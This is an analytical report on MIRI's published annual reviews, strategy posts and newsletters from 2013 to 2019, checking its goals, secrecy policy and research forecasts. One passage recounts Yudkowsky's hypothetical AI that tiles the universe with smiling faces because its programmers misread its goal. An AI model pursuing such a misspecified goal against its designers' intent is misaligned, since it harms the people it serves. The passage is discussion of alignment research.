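# MIRI's annual reviews and self-assessments, 2013 to 2019

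## Finding and reading MIRI's reviews

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Between December 2013 and May 2019, it published a review of each year from 2013 to 2018 on its blog. An outsider can read these reviews alongside MIRI's strategy posts, fundraising appeals and monthly newsletters to check how well it predicted and judged its own work.

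MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* on Friendly AI research, it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, until 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. In early 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work. At the end of that year, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff.

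MIRI's field is now called AI alignment, which means making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. MIRI earlier called its own work on this Friendly AI research. In the February instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the director, Luke Muehlhauser, defined this as work on the technical sub-problems of designing an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. Typically this meant turning a philosophical problem into a mathematical one and then developing the mathematics into engineering. He distinguished it from strategic research, on how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it, and from expository research, which explains finished work that nobody has yet written up clearly. A year later he included expository research in strategic research, so the output counts under those headings in the first and second reviews are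 not directly comparable.

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011. Nate Soares succeeded him on 1 June 2015. Malo Bourgon, the program manager in 2013 and chief operating officer from 2016, wrote the reviews from 2015's onward. Muehlhauser therefore reviewed his own decisions as director, while Bourgon reviewed an organisation that Soares led and he helped run.

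### The six reviews and their dates

| Year reviewed | Author | Published | Days after the year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Luke Muehlhauser | five posts, 20 December 2013 to 2 April 2014 | 92 (last post) |
| 2014 | Luke Muehlhauser | 22 March 2015 | 81 |
| 2015 | Malo Bourgon | 29 July 2016 | 211 |
| 2016 | Malo Bourgon | 28 March 2017 | 87 |
| 2017 | Malo Bourgon | 28 November 2018 | 332 |
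| 2018 | Malo Bourgon | 31 May 2019 | 151 |

Muehlhauser opened MIRI's *2013 in Review* with a plan for six posts: operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research, fundraising, and a strategic plan for mid-2014. The first five make up the review, while the sixth belongs with the strategy posts because it looks forward.

He did not write another review that long. In a footnote to its review of 2014, MIRI explained that it had written a single, shorter post because the change of focus had made 2013 unusually complicated and the five-part review had taken more effort than it was worth. MIRI also said in the footnote that it had changed the period covered. The fundraising figures for "2013" ran from March 2013 to the end of February 2014, because winter donations often arrived late. The 2014 review covered the calendar year, so January and February 2014 are counted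 in both.

Readers waited seven months for the review of 2015, and Bourgon did not explain why. He apologised for the wait for the 2017 review. MIRI explained that a catalogue of that year's activities would have been much less informative without a reference to its 2018 research update, which set out the reasoning behind the new work. Bourgon planned to publish the next review in the first quarter of 2019, but it appeared two months late.

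Anyone deciding in the first ten months of 2018 whether to support MIRI had no review of 2017 to consult, and the 2018 fundraiser was already open when it came out. A late reviewer also judges the year knowing what happened next. Bourgon's general verdict on the research directions of 2017 describes how MIRI felt about them "at year's end in 2018". In the 2015 review, Bourgon credited the year with an advance that MIRI completed at the very beginning of 2016, and tempered a disappointing result with optimism based on later work.

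No review of 2019 seems to have appeared. The list of Bourgon's posts on the MIRI blog goes straight from the 2019 fundraiser to *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020). Another staff member could have written a review, but Bourgon's 2020 post cites remarks from December 2019, the month of the fundraiser, for MIRI's view of its 2019 research. The nearest substitute is the fundraiser post, in which MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff against a two-year goal of about ten, with a ninth due in February, and quoted Soares's judgement that progress had been "slower than expected" but steady.

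### What each kind of post is good for

Strategy posts are the best evidence of what MIRI meant to do. MIRI (2013) published its strategy in April 2013, before the year's results existed, so nobody could have fitted the goals to them. A review is the best evidence of what MIRI thought it had done, but its author chooses which old goals to mention. In *2016 in Review* (2017), for instance, Bourgon said he would compare the year's activities with "previously stated goals and predictions" and quoted three goals outstanding from mid-2015. A reader has to check the earlier posts to find out whether he left any out.

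Fundraiser posts are written to persuade people to give, which is a reason to discount their evaluative language. Their budgets and hiring plans are more useful because readers can check them against what MIRI later did. Fundraiser posts also sometimes replaced strategy posts. In 2015 MIRI issued no mid-year plan and instead laid out several strategies that depended on how much its summer fundraiser raised. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) introduced the appeal by saying that this was "a critical moment in the field of AI". Anyone checking that year's goals first needs to establish which funding level MIRI reached, since that determines which plan applied.

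Soares's admission about 2019 deserves some weight for the opposite reason. He made it in a post asking for $1 million, where a disappointing result was awkward to mention. He immediately followed it with his reasons for expecting better results soon, so readers get the bad news together with MIRI's preferred interpretation.

### The newsletters

Muehlhauser launched the monthly newsletter in July 2012 (Muehlhauser 2012). In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he reported a fairly stable audience, which grew about 9.5 per cent from 9,152 subscribers in January 2013 to 10,024 on 22 December. Ten issues give an idea of how the newsletter developed: one from summer 2013; January 2015; August, September, November and December 2016; January and May 2017; April 2018; and August 2019.

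The early issues of MIRI's newsletter were letters. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) wrote to supporters in his own name, reflected on the need for more altruists and asked for donations before a matching offer expired on 15 August. By 2016 the newsletter had become a digest in three parts: research updates, general updates, and news and links. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reposted several of the 2016 issues and credited the December one to Rob Bensinger of MIRI's staff. By April 2018 the newsletter had only two parts, "Updates" and "News and links", and was unsigned.

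Most entries in the later issues are a line or two with a link. In the September 2016 issue, which is typical, MIRI listed new forum posts, two research workshops, two research appointments, two administrative hires and a gift of $300,000, followed by nine items of news from elsewhere. Such entries are useful for dating events. MIRI reported there that Abram Demski had accepted a research fellowship, while Bourgon counted him among the hires of 2017, the year he joined. Both statements are correct, but someone counting hires from both kinds of source could easily count him twice.

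These ten issues contain few goals, and the explicit ones concern money. One is the 2013 appeal. Another is in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, where Bensinger (2016) wrote that MIRI was halfway to the $160,000 it needed to cover a funding shortfall. That statement is also the closest the sample comes to an admission of failure. A month earlier, MIRI (2016) had said that new research hires depended on its being confident in its funding over the next few years, and a month later it called the year-end push a success. For research and strategy, the newsletter mostly referred readers to other sources. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) has one sentence on a strategy update that changed the organisation's forecasts and priorities, and in April 2018 MIRI linked to its research predictions for the year without repeating any of them.

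MIRI did give a date for one research promise. In August 2016 it wrote that it would announce a breakthrough "this month" in logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not yet proved or refuted. The September issue contains neither the announcement nor a notice of delay, but Bourgon's review of 2016 presents what is evidently the same work, Scott Garrabrant's logical inductors, as the year's biggest news. The slip was trivial, but only a reader who compared consecutive issues would have noticed it.

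MIRI sometimes used the newsletter to follow up a forecast. MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) returns to a researcher's January 2017 prediction that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a language test, within two years. The prediction held, but after two and a half years systems had reached 89.0 and 90.4 per cent. MIRI had quoted the forecast in an essay on how hard it is to foresee AI progress, so the follow-up served that argument and was not a check on MIRI's own plans.

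Two newsletters from just after the period show how much their content depended on what the writer chose to include. In MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the item on the 2019 fundraiser gives the total of $601,120 and thanks the donors, but doesn't mention that the campaign missed its $1 million goal. Colm Ó Riain, who worked on MIRI's fundraising, reported the shortfall in a blog post. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), by contrast, opens with bad news. The organisation's "biggest update" was that it had made less concrete progress than it expected on its newer research and was scaling that research back.

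### Checking one figure

Reading a review alongside the newsletters can add detail, as with the 2014 winter fundraiser. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) thanked more than 80 donors for completing the matching challenge, "raising $200,000 for our research program". In the 2014 review, two months later, he again put the total at about $200,000 and added that this included $100,000 in matching funds from the Thiel Foundation, investor Peter Thiel's philanthropic foundation.

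The totals agree, but the two texts give different pictures of MIRI's support. A reader who saw only the newsletter might put the average gift at close to $2,500. That is about twice the average from donors other than the foundation, which supplied half the money. Muehlhauser did not conceal the match, since he called it a matching challenge, but he left out its size. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Muehlhauser wrote both texts and presumably used the same donation records.

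### The limits of self-reporting

Everyone who wrote these posts worked for MIRI, and colleagues helped with some of them. Bourgon thanked Bensinger for substantial contributions to the 2015 review, and Bensinger, Ó Riain and Matthew Graves for their contributions to the next one. At the start of the 2013 review, Muehlhauser explained that MIRI's staff held a variety of views, so he would usually be speaking for himself and not for the organisation. His verdicts that year are one well-placed person's impressions, and for strategic and expository research he based them on his own reasoning and a few conversations with people who already followed MIRI closely.

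He also wrote that the 2013 review was mostly qualitative because MIRI had not found numbers that tracked what it cared about. He blamed this partly on himself, because he had set no deadlines for the work on metrics, and called his reasons for not setting them "poor". In the outreach section, he judged that networking events at which staff talked about the control of superintelligent machines had produced "negligible value". Such admissions make the review more credible than a promotional document, because an executive has little to gain from inventing them. He had more to gain from favourable verdicts, so those need outside evidence wherever there is any.

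Donors were among the readers. The anonymous supporter in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) looked through the blog and papers before giving, but mostly to check a decision already made through discussions on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning popularized by Yudkowsky's writing. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser described a survey of people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013. Roughly half of the 35 or so who replied mentioned excitement about the new technical focus and its results. Reports of research progress therefore mattered for income, and he ended the post by inviting readers to donate.

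Some pages have also changed since publication. Two weeks after publishing the fundraising post, Muehlhauser replaced its chart of total donations at a donor's request and revised other figures to match corrections in MIRI's database. He noted those changes at the top of the page. The archived newsletter of July 2012 has no such notice, but somebody must have edited it later, because it uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the organisation did not adopt until the following year. The change is harmless, but it shows that the wording of an old post may differ from what subscribers read at the time.

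Another difficulty is that MIRI began keeping more of its research private in 2017. In its review of 2018, MIRI warned that its assessments of published work were not a good proxy for its overall progress. Outsiders can check those assessments against the publications, but must rely on the staff's account of the rest.

MIRI's finances were subject to stronger outside checks than its research. Bourgon promised an independent accountant's report on the 2015 finances, and California law required an audit once MIRI had raised more than $2 million in a year, as it did in 2016. The most thorough outside check on the research also came in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, commissioned reviews of five recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" and awarded it $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research.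 Bourgon acknowledged in his review of that year that the commissioned reviews were "generally quite critical". MIRI had some part in the process, since it described the five pieces as among its best and its staff read the grantmaker's page before publication.

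## Checking the strategic goals and the changing account of MIRI's purpose

### The turn to mathematics in 2013

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and make Friendly AI mathematics its main line of research. It decided this after about three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. By then, its training in rational thinking had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

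MIRI doubted that further outreach would add much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were also taking it up, and had more prestige than MIRI. MIRI's case against strategic research was mostly practical, since few people knew enough to do it well and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. A mathematician, however, could take an interest in a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. MIRI's example was Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had commented on one of its draft results within hours after it appeared on the blog.

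MIRI's plan for the year was to hold several workshops, describe open problems for outside mathematicians, host visiting fellows and perhaps hire researchers. It set no minimum for any of these, so a reader can check only whether it did them at all. Thirty-five researchers attended its five workshops. MIRI had expected four to eight people at each workshop after the first, but three of those four were larger.

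The first workshop lasted three weeks and made the most progress on three problems. Paul Christiano's problem was to build a probabilistic logic that can describe its own truth, which ordinary logic cannot do. Patrick LaVictoire's problem concerned programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Benja Fallenstein worked on the "Löbian obstacle", which makes it hard for a system that relies on proofs to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

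In MIRI's review of the year's Friendly AI research, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops and problem descriptions had three aims: to find people to hire, to expose more researchers to Friendly AI, and to make progress on the problems. He judged that they had achieved all three, but wrote that the exposure "didn't lead to as much independent Friendly AI work as I had hoped". Recruitment succeeded, since two participants joined the staff in April 2014. However, in the April 2013 post, MIRI had presented the workshops as a better way than hiring to learn how to do the research, and had not included recruitment among their aims.

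Muehlhauser thought that MIRI needed more experienced participants. Almost all of those who came were under 30, and only three held faculty posts. The researchers he most wanted to work with often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough to follow without a lot of effort. He also found that people made more useful progress when they thought of their work as Friendly AI research. This weakened one of the reasons for the new strategy, because MIRI had counted on mathematicians who cared only about the mathematics.

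### Objections from outside

In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript, along with a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved.

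In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should aim to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research for everyone to use. He also asked whether its technical problems would be valuable in either case, and whether it was engaging the right people. Muehlhauser replied that nobody else was likely to start the technical work. He also expected the work to yield strategic insights that nobody could reach "from a philosopher's chair", and to attract very able people who could then think about strategy too.

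Much of the argument concerned testing. Steinhardt favoured statistical methods and thought logical ones unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that a system might behave well in 10,000 simulations and still fail once it became far more capable, because its new circumstances would differ from the tests. He imagined an AI that makes people happy only because that is how it can get them to smile. Once it could produce smiling faces directly, it would fill the universe with them.

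Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that to make people smile, the AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy, which fits badly with such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. In his view, evidence can correct a system's false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects its wrong values.

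The participants also disagreed about how far MIRI had to develop a problem before academics could take it over. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a description in plain English would be enough, since academics are trained to formalise problems. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would first have to get the problem 50 to 80 per cent solved. The complaints that Muehlhauser reported soon gave MIRI some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because researchers were asking for more formality. They have no bearing on Karnofsky's question of whether the problems were worth solving. Karnofsky also thought that many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that there might not be time by then.

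### 2014: "tested and validated"

Eight months later, Muehlhauser wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to scale. His evidence was that the research had advanced in many areas, that other organisations had succeeded at outreach, and that AI researchers were beginning to ask for a technical agenda. This made a fair case that MIRI could produce the results it was looking for and that there was some demand for them, but it did not test whether those results would make advanced AI safer, which the critics had doubted. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that newcomers found it hard to contribute at the workshops, so future ones would be mostly for people who already knew the research.

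MIRI's goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more research, recruit more researchers and raise more money. In MIRI's review of 2014, Muehlhauser counted 14 technical papers and reports, up from 10 in 2013. He pointed out that seven of the earlier ten were unusually short, so the real increase was probably larger, although he also counted a series of blog posts as one of the 14. MIRI had put recruitment ahead of fundraising that year, but Muehlhauser wrote that growth of the research programme "fell short of my earlier goals", mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to launch new recruitment schemes.

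With its expert interviews, MIRI met a target that was the wrong one to set. It published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, or about 2.7 a month. In MIRI's review of that year's strategic research, Muehlhauser called them highly efficient. Each took a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analysis post and 10 to 60 for an in-depth one. He therefore set a goal of four or more interviews a month for 2014.

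MIRI published 54 interviews in 2014, although midway through the year it lowered their priority because of "apparent diminishing returns". It had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014, and it continued to publish them after that decision. Muehlhauser reported that strategic output had decreased "as planned" and closely matched earlier goals. Analysis posts did fall, from 23 to 15, but the number of interviews more than tripled.

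The goal was to publish a certain number of interviews, but Muehlhauser wanted the interviews to test MIRI's assumptions, teach it things relevant to strategy and build relationships with experts. He had already reported that the 2013 research led to only small changes of view, though many of the interviews had built useful relationships. He had also suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence, which would have been a better measure, but his review of 2014 contains no such survey. MIRI deserves more credit for changing course midway than for reaching its target number of interviews.

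### Academic ambitions under Soares

When Soares introduced himself to the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, he described MIRI's focus as the technical problems of long-term AI safety, much as Muehlhauser had. That summer MIRI set several goals that would bring it closer to universities. One was a visiting scholar programme that would pay professors' summer salaries while they worked with MIRI staff on shared interests.

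In the 2015 review, Bourgon (2016) reported that the planned summer of joint work had "morphed into" a three-week colloquium series. More than fifty researchers came for shorter visits, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The colloquium reached more people than the original plan would have, but it was a poor substitute for joint work. MIRI also won a $75,000 grant for a closer collaboration with Russell on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction. In its 2016 review, MIRI (2017) reported that the project had been cancelled because it could not fill the postdoctoral post in time.

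Another goal was to produce "a few high-quality publications in elite venues". Bourgon credited MIRI with "moderate (but not great)" progress, mainly for two papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In his review of 2016, he listed the same two papers as publications in "a top AI conference", without the earlier reservation. He also listed the goals from mid-2015 that were still outstanding, and left out both the visiting scholars and the elite venues. He apparently considered both goals closed, although MIRI had used a substitute for the first and made only moderate progress on the second.

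In August 2016, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy post that staff had spent much of the first half of the year writing up results and proposals. He planned to work through a further backlog of papers, which he expected to interest more academics. By October he considered the time spent on write-ups one of MIRI's main errors of the year. In the next review, Bourgon accordingly gave both paper-writing and academic events a lower priority. The reversal suggests that MIRI had set its publication goal without allowing for the research time it would take up.

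### The machine learning agenda

The August 2016 post also announced the largest change to MIRI's research since 2013. About half of the research effort would go to a new programme led by Jessica Taylor, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The rest would stay with agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. Taylor's team would look for ways to align highly capable AI systems, assuming these would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. Soares also hoped the programme would draw machine learning researchers into alignment research.

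The team focused on designing systems that remain safe despite errors and on specifying the values those systems should pursue. MIRI held three workshops on the agenda in 2016 and hired an assistant research fellow to support Taylor. Bourgon nevertheless reported relatively little progress in both areas, partly because the work was still very preliminary and partly because the write-ups had taken up research time.

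In 2017 MIRI reduced the programme. Bourgon explained in MIRI's review of that year that the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than those on its other agendas. In a separate passage on spending, he mentioned that the researchers working on them had moved on, on good terms, to other projects. He did not say whether they left because MIRI was losing confidence in the agenda or the agenda shrank because they left. Either way, the trial was short, since MIRI had given the programme half its effort for at most a little over a year and had spent part of that time writing up results and research proposals.

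The timing is also odd, because MIRI was cutting back Taylor's agenda as it came to see the agenda's premise as more likely. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Rob Bensinger reported that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's, sooner than before, though they still gave a medium-to-high probability to its not arriving by 2035. MIRI therefore put more weight on scenarios in which AGI shares features with present-day machine learning, as Taylor's agenda assumed. Cutting the agenda back could still have been sensible if the problems were intractable, but Bourgon gave little detail on which approaches had failed.

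### From a temporary measure to nondisclosure by default

The 2017 strategy post also introduced "very preliminary and exploratory" research that MIRI would keep private "at least through late 2017". MIRI chose privacy to avoid speeding up AGI and to spare its researchers from weighing the risks of every new result. It promised to reassess in the fall how much effort to put into the research and whether to make any of it public.

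Bourgon did not report the outcome of that reassessment in his review of 2017, but wrote that MIRI had been "increasingly adopting" a policy of withholding many of its results since early that year. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said that most results would now stay inside MIRI unless it made a specific decision to release them, usually because it expected a safety benefit. MIRI had thus extended a measure for one exploratory programme, which had a review date, to most of its research, with no end date.

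Soares mainly argued that it is hard to predict what a basic insight will lead to. He thought it would be harmless to publish an alignment advance similar to interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning, and a similar insight might help people build dangerous systems. He wrote that researchers who worried about this had been holding back ideas and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

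He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get feedback, deprive other researchers of its insights, and cause other problems. He expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" but thought that MIRI would still make faster progress overall.

The policy accompanied a narrower account of MIRI's purpose. In his review of 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a new field of research. In 2016 Soares described the primary goal over the same period as technical progress, though he still wanted to "nurture the field". By November 2018 he wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, and not to build a field or influence anyone. MIRI's activities were broader than this account. In MIRI's review of 2018, Bourgon reported eight workshops for computer scientists and retraining grants, and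 described such activities as ways to increase the amount of alignment research in the world.

### The new research and its failure

In 2018 Soares described MIRI's research aim as "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. The programme begun in 2017 pursued this through software and experiments as well as mathematics. Its most ambitious aim was a new basis for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good solutions. Machine learning mostly relies on gradient descent, which improves a system through many small adjustments and tends to produce systems that are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted an alternative designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

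Bourgon's account of 2018 was also favourable. He called progress "steady and significant" and in line with MIRI's high expectations, but significantly slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. The slowness was a warning, but he gave no milestones for judging how serious it was. In December 2019 MIRI still spoke of steady progress but admitted that the concrete results were disappointing.

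In MIRI's strategy update of December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, since he thought alignment researchers were working against a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to new experiments.

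The failure shows that donors could learn little from Bourgon's description of 2018 about the project's chances of success. The description may still have been accurate, because a project can advance steadily and still be too slow to matter. The failure also bears on the 2013 argument over whether designers needed to build in safety from the ground up. Steinhardt had doubted that they did, and MIRI's most direct attempt to find the foundations for doing so did not succeed. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this shows the task is hard, not that the alternatives are safe. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of those alternatives too.

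Agent foundations, a separate programme, continued to produce public work. In 2020 MIRI highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on reasoning when none of the available hypotheses is true.

In MIRI's mission update of January 2024 (MIRI 2024), Bourgon, by then chief executive, repeated Soares's verdict and extended it to the whole field, writing that it had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". During 2021 and 2022, MIRI had looked for better plans while supporting both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. It now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment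 in time and relatively more hopeful about such an agreement.

This reversed the 2013 decision to do less outreach, though the new outreach had a different purpose and a wider audience. Bourgon explained that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings of extinction than MIRI expected. In 2013, Karnofsky and Amodei had argued that it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky had thought it hard. The response in 2023 gives Karnofsky and Amodei's view some support, but they had meant rallying people to useful action, and MIRI still considered its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed.

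MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team was leaving at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. According to the LessWrong version, MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's sponsorship. By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) was supporting only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house.

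On the fundraiser's main page, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Its earlier accounts were less simple. Muehlhauser had written that most of MIRI's effort went into outreach from 2006 until early 2013, and in 2024 Bourgon described those years as mainly spent building communities and fields. Bourgon also recalled that MIRI's original goal in 2000 was to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI turned to alignment only around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong.

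## Checking the research forecasts

In December 2013, Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI had no good numbers for its progress. He wrote in MIRI's review of that year's operations that he wanted to measure what mattered, even if other things were easier to count. But improvements to the office, donor records and payroll had taken much of the executives' time, and "figuring out how to measure progress" had seemed too abstract to give a deadline. He promised to delegate more and to set regular deadlines for the work on metrics. MIRI was also trying out a system of objectives and performance indicators used at Intel and Google.

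In his next review he counted papers, which measures how much MIRI wrote but is weak evidence of how much it learned. MIRI began rating its progress only in 2016, after Soares had taken over.

### How the progress scores work

MIRI rated progress in each area of its research on a five-point scale: 1 meant "limited", 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". It published only the words at first and added the numbers in its 2017 strategy post. Each score was based on the largest single result, so a year with ten modest results scored 3, the same as a year with one.

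Soares made the forecasts for 2015, 2016 and 2017, and Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, made those for 2018. The two of them also supplied the scores, so they were judging progress they had predicted themselves.

Each forecast combined the chance of an important result with its likely size in a single number. For 2017, Soares gave decision theory a 3 because he thought minor insights were most likely, with a medium-low chance of large ones. The score doesn't show those chances separately, so nobody can check whether he estimated them correctly.

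The forecasts up to 2017 covered five areas. Logical uncertainty, which concerns unproven mathematical claims, shared a score with naturalized induction, which concerns how an agent can learn about a world it is part of. Decision theory concerns how an agent should compare the consequences of its options, including those it will not choose. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can trust a more capable agent whose reasoning it cannot follow in detail. Error tolerance covers ways to keep an AI system safe and correctable when its designers have made mistakes. Value specification concerns how to give a system the right goals, for example by having it learn what people value.

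Soares wrote down his expectations for 2015 in 2016, when he already knew the results. He made his 2016 forecasts earlier that year and published them in MIRI's August strategy post, where he promised to publish future ones early in the year. MIRI kept that promise. Soares recorded the 2017 forecasts on 21 March, and Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 covered February to December.

Each cell below gives the forecast, then the score.

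| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains that Garrabrant then redrew the categories. He put logical uncertainty and naturalized induction under embedded world-models, the problem of modelling a large physical environment that has no sharp boundary with the agent. He moved most work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification to robust delegation, the problem of building a highly capable agent that people can trust with a task. He also added subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping the parts of an AI system from working towards unintended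 goals, and a category for everything else.

| Research area, 2018 | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

MIRI did not publish an accuracy rate, so the calculations below are original to this report. They are rough because the scale only ranks results, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

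Ten of the 20 forecasts were exactly right, and the average error across all 20 was 0.9 points. Overestimates and underestimates each added up to 9 points, so MIRI was neither consistently optimistic nor pessimistic. In 2018, however, every miss was an overestimate.

Predicting that each score would stay the same as the year before would have been about as accurate as MIRI's forecasts. MIRI had scored the same area the year before in 13 cases, if one accepts its own conversion of the 2017 scores into the new categories. In those cases, the "same as last year" rule would have missed by 12 points in total, while MIRI's forecasts missed by 14. The difference is too small to show that the rule was better, but the similar results suggest that inside knowledge of the research added little. MIRI did do better than guessing 3 every time, which would have missed by 24 points over all 20 forecasts,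 compared with MIRI's 18.

Part of the explanation is that Soares repeated forecasts that had just failed. He expected modest progress in error tolerance in 2015, but MIRI made only limited progress. In the 2015 review, Bourgon suggested that corrigibility might be harder than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for advances in logical uncertainty. Soares forecast modest progress again for 2016, when the new machine learning agenda made the area a priority, but progress was again limited (a score of 1). For Vingean reflection, he twice forecast less progress than MIRI made.

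The late recording does not seem to have made the early forecasts look more accurate. The ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 missed by an average of 1.0 points, and the ten for 2017 and 2018 missed by 0.8. Five forecasts in each group were exactly right.

### Logical induction

The two high scores of 2016, the 5 for logical uncertainty and the unexpected 4 for Vingean reflection, came mainly from Garrabrant's work on logical induction.

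MIRI had begun by dividing the problem of logical uncertainty in two. First, a reasoner's probabilities should be consistent with logical relationships. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to no more than 1. Second, the probabilities should reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof that they are equally common. MIRI had an algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible.

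Garrabrant met both requirements by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim is like a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the ticket's price is the probability the reasoner gives the claim. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the tickets for two incompatible claims cost $1.20 together, a trader could sell both and pay out at most $1. If the prices ignored a pattern in the digits of π, a trader who had noticed the pattern could profit from it. A reasoner who removes such opportunities in the long run therefore respects both logic and patterns. The algorithm is a theoretical ideal and much too slow for practical use.

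Logical inductors also give sensible probabilities to claims about their own beliefs. According to MIRI's review of 2016, this helped solve several problems about how agents can trust their successors. MIRI had seen no major advance on those problems since late 2012 and had planned to work on them less.

Soares's forecasts for the two areas did not fit together well. He expected little from Vingean reflection, partly because he doubted that easy results remained without more progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory. Yet he forecast sizable progress in logical uncertainty, and when he published the forecasts he mentioned that MIRI already had a sizable result to announce. His correct forecast of 5 for logical uncertainty therefore deserves little credit, because readers cannot tell whether he made it before or after the discovery. His second forecast of 1 for Vingean reflection,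 in March 2017, is harder to explain because he knew by then how useful the new tools had been, though he expected fewer new public results in general.

Soares had also set a target that MIRI could more clearly miss. In its 2016 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI described his "very ambitious" benchmark of a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it studies. A naturalized version would be part of its world. In a comment on the forum post *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, a writer who was evidently Soares listed five kinds of algorithm that would count as important parts of a solution. He wrote that without concrete progress, he would lose confidence in MIRI's approach over the next four years and eventually change course.

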